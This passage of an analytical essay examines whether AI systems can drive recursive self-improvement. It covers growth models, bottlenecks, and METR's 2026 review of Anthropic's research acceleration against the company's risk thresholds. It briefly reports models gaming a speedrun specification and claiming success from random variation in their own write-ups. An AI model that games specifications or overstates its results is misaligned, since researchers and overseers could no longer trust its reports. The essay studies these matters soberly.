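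The human experts didn't invent any new methods either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modified methods. On these tasks, with 40 hours on one chip, the way to get a good score was to find the right combination of known methods, and a researcher could beat the best expert without having a new idea. So the finding doesn't show that people are more inventive than AI systems.

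A made-up case shows how both results can hold. Suppose the best possible combination of known methods would score 100 on some task, and a method nobody has thought of would score 130. The best expert reaches 80 in 40 hours, and an AI system reaches it in about 17, which makes the system 2.3 times as efficient. That figure measures how fast the system searches among known methods, so we can't infer from it whether the system would ever find the new one.

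Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, similarly distinguish between shallow and deep improvements. Their examples of deep improvements include Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights that came from original research in 2024. It cut the time needed to train a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An AI system has beaten the best human versions of a piece of chip software by more than 15%, but the engineers who set the problem found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

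Shallow improvements are easy to recognise in another contest, where the goal is to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to the 2026 report *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. Their starting method made 10.5 passes through the data, and every run by either model cut this to between 9 and 9.75.

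Invention is only part of the explanation. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the rejected papers three points out of four for originality, the paper's highest mark. The agents mainly lacked judgement about when a question had been answered and when to start again. TasteVal's tasks required little of this judgement because they came with a question and a measure of success.

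Models also account poorly for random variation. The strongest experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This hurt its result in TasteVal less than it might have, because the final score came from data that the researcher never saw. In Epoch AI's test, where the models wrote up their own results, they claimed success based on random variation.

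It is less clear how well models judge an experiment before they see any results. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, and ranked them. Another system then tried to run them all. Three AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiments the models had written down first. Human auditors might have ranked the experiments differently. Still, the result suggests that the models' efficiency in TasteVal owes much to what they learned from each experiment before designing the next.

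This matters for self-improvement to the extent that the next AI system depends on new ideas. A company can make a better model by combining known methods well and training it on more chips, and current models can already help a great deal with combining methods. If AI models never did more than that, they would bring new models closer to the best that known methods allow, but people would have to supply the ideas that raise that limit.

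The boundary seems to be moving. In TasteVal, submissions that changed the structure of a known method were rare in every model before GPT-5.6 Sol and became more common after it. In the image-classifier contest, Fable built on a record-holding solution that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

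## Do the gains keep up over many rounds?

Suppose that each AI system is a better builder of AI than the last, and that its skill reaches the product. Every round then brings a better system, but the improvements may still get smaller. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even with endless rounds, the total comes to

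1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The process ends about 21% above its starting point, and the first three rounds produce 18 of those 21 points.

The total of shrinking gains doesn't always have a limit. If each round's gain were 10% divided by the round number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total would eventually pass any level, though it would take more than 600 rounds to double. The first two gains are the same in both series, so an observer who had seen only two rounds couldn't tell which was under way.

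McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out because they require a fixed minimum improvement in every round. His reply answers the objection to the argument's logic, but it doesn't show that real machines would improve by that much. If each improvement is half the one before, some machine will soon be unable to build a successor that is better by the required minimum, and the premise that every machine can do so is false.

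McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method probably wouldn't lead to superintelligence, but he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new ones. He similarly argued that progress needn't stop at a design that no small change improves, because designers can also make a large change to reach a promising one. That may be true of very able designers, but current models are worst at finding new kinds of methods.

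### The growth equation

Recent work describes the process with an equation. Let *A* again stand for how efficiently AI uses computation, and *Ȧ* ("A dot") for the rate at which *A* is rising. Then

*Ȧ* = *kA*ʳ,

where *k* sets the overall pace and *r* determines whether growth speeds up or slows down as *A* rises. In the version that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines,

*r* = 1 + λ − β.

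The Greek letters come from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as much labour produces improvements twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the labour multiplies the rate of improvement by only 1.68. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth rate that the same amount of labour produces falls by 29%.

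When AI systems do the research and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling *A* also doubles the research labour. With these values, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.68 and ideas being harder to find multiplies it by 0.71, so growth is 19% faster than before. If β were 0.75, the two effects would cancel, and if it were 1, growth would slow. Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, which makes *r* greater than 1.

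The next table shows *A* in all three cases, starting from 1 with *k* equal to 1 per year and λ equal to 0.75.

| Years | *r* = 0.75 (β = 1) | *r* = 1 (β = 0.75) | *r* = 1.25 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

In the last column, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months and each later one takes 16% less time than the one before, so all the doublings, however many there are, fit into four years. In the first column, where *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, but *A* still passes 100 in less than nine years. It also grows without limit, whereas Chalmers's series ends at 21%. Evidence of diminishing returns, with *r* below 1, would therefore count against an explosion but not against a very large improvement.

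The three columns also differ little after one year. Published estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so an observer could easily mistake one case for another.

Nobody who works on these models seems to expect *A* to become infinite. Something would stop the growth first. A curve can fit the past well and still fail just when its predictions become dramatic, as happened with world population. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted past population growth with a curve of the same kind as the last column and had population reaching infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites have population levelling off at around 11 billion.

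### Rounds take time

In the equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is an artifact of the equation's form. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A* instead of a power of *A*. This could happen if *A* measured the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew. Starting from 2, with natural logarithms and a rate constant of 1 per year, *A* would reach about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but *A* is still finite at every date.

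Ord's second correction matters more. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in *A* immediately helped to produce the next. But a new model contributes nothing to research until its developers have designed and trained it. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. We can see its effect by taking the case of *r* = 1.25 and letting the gains feed back only at the end of each round:

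| Length of a round | *A* after three years | *A* after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 256 | infinite |
| Six months | 22 | 106 |
| One year | 11 | 30 |

If every round takes the same time, only a finite number fit into four years. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* can't become infinite, however large the gains are. *A* can become infinite in that time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time still grows without limit. But if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

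If each round takes half as long as the one before, even gains of 10% divided by the number of the round would take *A* to infinity at a fixed date. Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on would still level off at a total of 21%, only sooner. A true vertical rise needs both rounds that shrink towards zero and gains that add up without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the software around itself, take seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Designing a better pre-training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would start out exponential at a human pace, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get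 any shorter, and then level off.

None of this makes rapid progress impossible or safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. A single round of improvement can produce that kind of speed-up, so we can't infer from it whether later rounds will add more.

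### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish live in shallow water and bite easily, while those that remain are deeper and harder to catch. In one of his examples, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In another, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

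Thorstad's most relevant example for AI comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. The pace held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took eighteen times as much research to sustain as it had at the start. Thorstad concludes that AI is unlikely to be an exception.

The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with an explosion if the thing that improves also does the research. There were about 21 doublings in the 43 years, so each one took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they improved, each doubling would have doubled their labour, far more than the extra 14% they needed. In terms of the growth equation, β was well below λ. Real chip research also needs factories and equipment, however, which faster researchers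 can't produce just by thinking.

History may be a poor guide because human brains did all the research in Thorstad's examples, and they were no better at the end than at the beginning. A self-improving system puts its gains back into research, like the investor in Yudkowsky's comparison who reinvests the interest on his bonds. Some people go further and argue that a gradual rise is unlikely, because gains that produce further gains should either die out or explode unless *r* is exactly 1. But growth would look steady for years with *r* slightly below or above 1, and once rounds reach their minimum length, a constant percentage gain per round gives steady exponential growth.

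The dispute is therefore over how λ compares with β in AI research itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask the equivalent question of whether returns to software research are greater or less than one. If *A* grows at a steady percentage rate, its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β, so we can use that ratio to estimate the returns. For Moore's law, the ratio is about 5.

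*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same ratio for AI methods. It assumes that efficiency triples every year. The staff of leading companies and the supply of chips for experiments were also roughly tripling, so the ratio is 1, right on the border. AI methods have therefore needed much faster growth in research effort than chips did. The estimate is rough because no one outside the companies knows how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and running AI agents. Another estimate in the paper's review has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2.

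### Where the work gets stuck

The equation assumes that AI systems can do all the research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects three kinds of friction to prevent runaway self-improvement, even though AI already helps to improve itself. First, AI agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers get many methods to work together without weakening the model's existing abilities. Second, running more agents at once brings diminishing gains. Third, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

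To illustrate the second kind, Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose AI takes over 90% of a research project. Doing that part ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Lambert gives the example of a researcher who gains a lot from running three or four agents. Few people can find useful work for thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of three hundred tasks a day.

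The limit on the speedup depends on how much of the work stays with people. If AI takes over 99% of the work instead of 90%, the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, and if it takes over everything, Amdahl's law sets no limit. Lambert expects AI models to have the same difficulty directing other agents, but he bases this mainly on his experience of building models. His example of the researcher shows how hard it is for one person to direct a crowd, not how well agents could organise themselves.

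Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people remain in charge. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computation at all, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the part holding it back. Someone who measured the loop during a spurt would overestimate its strength over many rounds.

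### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the whole loop. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Judging from past models, gaining one more point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. With returns to research of 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model that is one point better raises research productivity by at least 15%.

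To test this, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a compound rise of 9% per point, well short of 15%.

At 9%, each point gained from outside the loop, for example by buying more chips, would lead to another 0.6 of a point through better research, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about two and a half points. The loop would more than double the effect of other improvements, but its gains would fade without them, much like Chalmers's series.

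Naam thinks the loop is much weaker, at a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs. On his figures, each outside point would produce a total of only about 1.1 to 1.25 points. He adds that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. His chart of the loop's strength refers to a model by the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and colleagues belong.

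In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the gap would be as large as Naam thinks if research productivity had risen only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 points. That is quite possible, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and because people's labour is only one part of research, so research as a whole speeds up less than its staff do. In another survey, by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

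Other uncertainties suggest the loop could be stronger. The average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI gave no help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent rate would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising. The threshold also depends on the returns to research. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year and research effort threefold, the loop needs only about 7% per point, so even the average of 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

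Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore reasonable but fragile, because changing a single input within its plausible range can reverse it. Naam's factor of five to ten is no more certain. It is more certain that AI can already speed up AI research without the loop being able to run on its own, which both they and Naam accept.

### Why the scale matters

Computer chess seems to offer clear evidence of diminishing returns. For more than thirty years from the 1980s, the ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes similar findings for Go, protein folding and weather prediction. It adds that if intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become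 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. If designing AI systems is like playing chess, an exponential rise in the designer's intelligence would bring only linear progress in its designs, rather than an intelligence explosion.

But a chess rating is a logarithm. In the usual system, called Elo, a lead of 100 points means that a player can expect 64% of the points against an opponent, counting a draw as half. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. The same progress can therefore look quite different depending on the measure:

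| Rating lead over a fixed opponent | Odds | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 300 | 5.6 | 85% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected share rises by less each time and can never pass 100%. A sceptic could cite the third column as proof of diminishing returns, and a believer could cite the second as proof of exponential growth. Chess programs needed exponentially more computation for each extra 100 points, but that doesn't show that 100 points is a small gain.

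Task length has the opposite weakness. METR's time horizon, a common measure of progress, is the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that, like the average time between mistakes, it could become infinite just because a model had stopped failing at the kind of task tested. Cost can mislead in a third way, because the price of a given result may fall tenfold a year while the best available result stays the same.

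Switching between a measure and its logarithm can change whether growth looks exponential, but it can't turn limited growth into unlimited growth, because a number grows without limit whenever its logarithm does. A measure with a maximum, such as a benchmark percentage, is different because it can saturate.

The test that Cunningham and colleagues use largely avoids the problem because it compares how much extra research a better model makes possible with how much the next improvement of the same size will need. If Epoch AI doubled every number on its index, the next point would take half as much extra research, but a model one point better would also supply half as much, so the comparison would come out the same. An assessor therefore doesn't have to decide whether a new model is 5% or 50% more intelligent than the last.

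## The checks applied to one company's claim

Anthropic is a good test case because it has published figures on how it builds AI systems and has let METR study data on the systems themselves. Most of the argument about the company in 2026 was over how to draw conclusions about one from the other.

### The production figures

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's production software, up from the low single digits before early 2025. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*, a summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, gives the 80% figure and also reports that a typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

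The 80% figure measures only the share of code that Claude wrote. That share could rise from 5% to 80% without the company producing more code or better code. The rise does suggest that Claude became more reliable and able to do more kinds of task, because engineers would be unlikely to accept so much of its work otherwise. The eightfold figure measures the rate of producing code, not models. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

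A third set of figures comes from the staff's own estimates. In March 2026 the median estimate was that Claude multiplied their output by four. By October the average was about twelve, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), though that number comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji. These figures also concern throughput, but as staff perceive it, and such perceptions can be badly wrong. In an early 2025 METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI partly explains that result, so it may apply less to Anthropic's staff, who are experienced with it.

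In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In METR's own survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but METR (2026) put the median gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

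"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, in which the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was helping that much.

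Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much extra research eight times as much code represents. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives

research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much as before.

He varied how easily code can substitute for other research work, and his estimate stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. If extra code is little use without extra thinking, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made their coding far more than eight times as fast to produce the observed output. That frees a lot of time for thinking. If code is a good substitute for thinking, researchers code for most of the day, and the same output implies a smaller speed-up per hour. The differences in coding time and hourly speed-up nearly cancel.

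The calculation depends much more on what the extra code is worth. A rough estimate from the 2025 trial is that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If so, the eightfold increase in code becomes 4.4-fold, and the gain in research falls to about twofold. Some of the extra code is also for things people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for looking at one experiment. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

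His formula assumes that people use their time in whatever way most helps research. A commenter on Kwa's post described a workplace where staff could test product ideas faster and more cheaply than before, but found good ones about as often as they always had. A company in that position could report the same production figures as Anthropic and still release the models it would have released anyway.

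### What METR measured

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

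Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. This is a measure of the product, so it can answer a question that counts of code can't. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa give the results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
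|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

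METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models and so overstated the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and 1.9 could still be right. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration.

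The unreleased models make that last explanation hard to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with the model Mythos, and an unchanged pace otherwise. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier document.

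A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A single good idea about training can speed up progress, whether a person or an AI has it. METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain all of the later rise, but another change of that kind could.

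METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, where a program or a grader can check whether an answer is right, and the evaluators did not all agree even about those.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The public text gives only part of the reasoning. METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The interviews contain evidence for both AI and other causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

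The 80% is the evaluators' subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had reached no consensus on the question. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't repeat the most important inference here, from faster progress to AI as its cause, and can only decide how far to trust the people who made it.

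The 80% is also easy to misread. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the doubling, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7.

The most specific objection concerns the chips used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

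software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplies research labour by *K* and the company also multiplies its experiment compute by *K*, progress speeds up by a factor of *K*. Based on the exponents, 55% of the speedup is due to AI and 45% to the added compute. AI would then have contributed 44 percentage points of METR's 80%, and the extra chips 36.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would do, not from a record of what Anthropic did. Chips are also scarce, and any used for experiments can't train models or serve customers. If the company did move chips to experiments, it would have done so because AI had made researchers faster, so one could fairly credit AI with the whole gain. That may be the better description of the company's history. But AI can't reproduce the gain by itself, because improving its successor's software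 doesn't create more chips. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, the lower share is the relevant one for self-improvement.

Anthropic's policy on managing AI risk gives it a formal reason to care about attribution. The policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version of that statement gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

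METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. The figures are so close to two that whether the threshold has been met depends on which baseline is used and whether gains from hiring and chips count toward the factor of two.

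### From code to capability

The production and product figures can be connected by arithmetic, starting from either end. Starting with code, each step makes the gain smaller:

| Stage | Gain |
|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times |
| Research labour, by Kwa's formula | 2.8 times |
| Growth rate of compute multipliers, by Greenblatt's model | 1.8 times |
| Growth rate of overall capability | 1.4 times |

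The third line assumes that experiment compute stays on its old path, so only the labour term changes, and 2.8^0.55 is about 1.8. The last line assumes that better methods and larger training runs used to contribute equally to progress. If one half goes 1.8 times as fast and the other keeps its old speed, the whole goes 1.4 times as fast. The code figure is from the second quarter of 2026, and the calculation leaves out any help outside coding, so the result doesn't contradict a higher figure for October.

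Cotra starts from the other end. She takes METR's doubling of overall progress as given and asks how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers that researchers have found. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates (measured on a logarithmic scale) add. Let *c* be the earlier growth rate of training compute, *m* the earlier growth rate of compute multipliers, and *m*′ the new one. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows as before, then

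*c* + *m*′ = 2(*c* + *m*), so *m*′/*m* = 2 + *c*/*m*.

Compute multipliers must therefore grow more than twice as fast, because they have to make up for the part of progress that did not speed up. If *c* and *m* were equal, the multipliers would have to grow three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

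The next step accounts for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the present speed-up in labour has to be about 10 times. She means a researcher who lives through ten days for every calendar day, which is more useful than having ten assistants.

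Cotra remarks that her result matches the staff's own estimate of twelve surprisingly well. The agreement is weak support. The staff's figure comes from an emoji poll, and Cotra's depends heavily on the number she starts with. The next table keeps her other assumptions, with *c* equal to *m* and before any allowance for ideas getting harder:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in compute multipliers | Speed-up in labour |
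|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3. The labour figure changes tenfold over that range, so almost any answer from the staff would have matched some row.

The result also depends on the assumption about *c* and *m*. The industry-wide figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show training compute growing about fivefold a year and better methods contributing a factor of two to six. With those figures, 2 + *c*/*m* is between 2.9 and 4.3, and a full doubling would take 8 to 19 times the labour. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew in step with labour, the squaring is no longer needed, and the middle column of the table also gives the labour figure. Researchers would then need to be only three times as fast for a doubling, which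 is close to what Kwa inferred from the code.

The allowance for harder ideas looks too small if AI has been driving the acceleration all year. Suppose better methods used to triple efficiency every year, AI then triples that growth rate, and β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. Labour has to be 9 times as fast at first. After three months, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would have been on the old trend, and labour has to be 16 times as fast to sustain the new growth rate. The requirement rises to 27 times after six months and 81 times after a year.

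No one at Anthropic reports a figure near 81. So if these values are roughly right, something besides AI labour must have caused much of the year's acceleration, such as extra experiment compute, hiring or a promising new research area where ideas were still easy to find. That fits METR's view that other causes were important at the start and AI became the main cause later. It fits less well with the idea that a tenfold gain in labour could sustain a doubled pace, let alone raise it further.

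### What forecasters concluded

METR's assessment changed some forecasts abruptly. In August, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its expectations had hardly moved. Even its most aggressive forecast at the time gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

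Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to imply exactly that speed-up. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

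They reached these dates in several ways. One method extends the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration and gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Another extrapolates from the staff's reports of their own productivity and gives mid-2028. A third takes the group's existing model and keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress by the amount METR estimated, which brings the median forward to February 2027. If those futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moves later again.

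The straight-line forecast is the most robust, because it doesn't assume an explosion or depend on who or what caused the recent progress. The filtered model is much less robust. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, either the model or the measurement was wrong. Filtering keeps the model and treats the measurement as correct, so the result comes from the small and possibly unusual minority of simulated futures that match it. The group looked for reasons its model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

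The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model and adopted a two-week wait for AI self-improvement, according to an Ars Technica report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These delays are a small example of what Chalmers called a defeater, since they affect what the company builds without changing what it can build.

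### Where the case stands on each check

Anthropic passes the first check, whether the product is better, for well-specified tasks. Its models have improved, probably faster than before. But a combined index can't fully separate the ability to do harder tasks from greater reliability.

The claim probably passes the second check, whether the maker's skill reaches the product. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute is hard to explain unless methods improved faster, and the interviews describe how AI would have contributed to that. But the share due to AI could be 80%, or it could be less than half, and most of the evidence that might narrow this down isn't public.

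For the third check, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to the right experiment. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on the same task, making a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. So the newer model helped more with a task that is part of building AI. This was a pilot with a single, clearly scored engineering task, and it showed a gain in throughput. In controlled tests, current models have been much weaker at inventing methods, so Anthropic passes this check for engineering and for choosing experiments but not yet for invention.

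The fourth check, whether the gains keep up, remains open. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and a year is too short to distinguish growth that feeds on itself from growth that will level off.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that others treated as one. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration requires better models to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more research even if chips are limited, and that research to produce better models. Davidson became much more confident of the first step, but only a little more confident of the last.

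Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about the middle link. Davidson argues that progress doubled because labour sped up, even though the growth of compute did not, and that this rules out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel most of the benefit. But if Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, the year's progress shows only what happens when labour and chips increase together, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have the extra chips.
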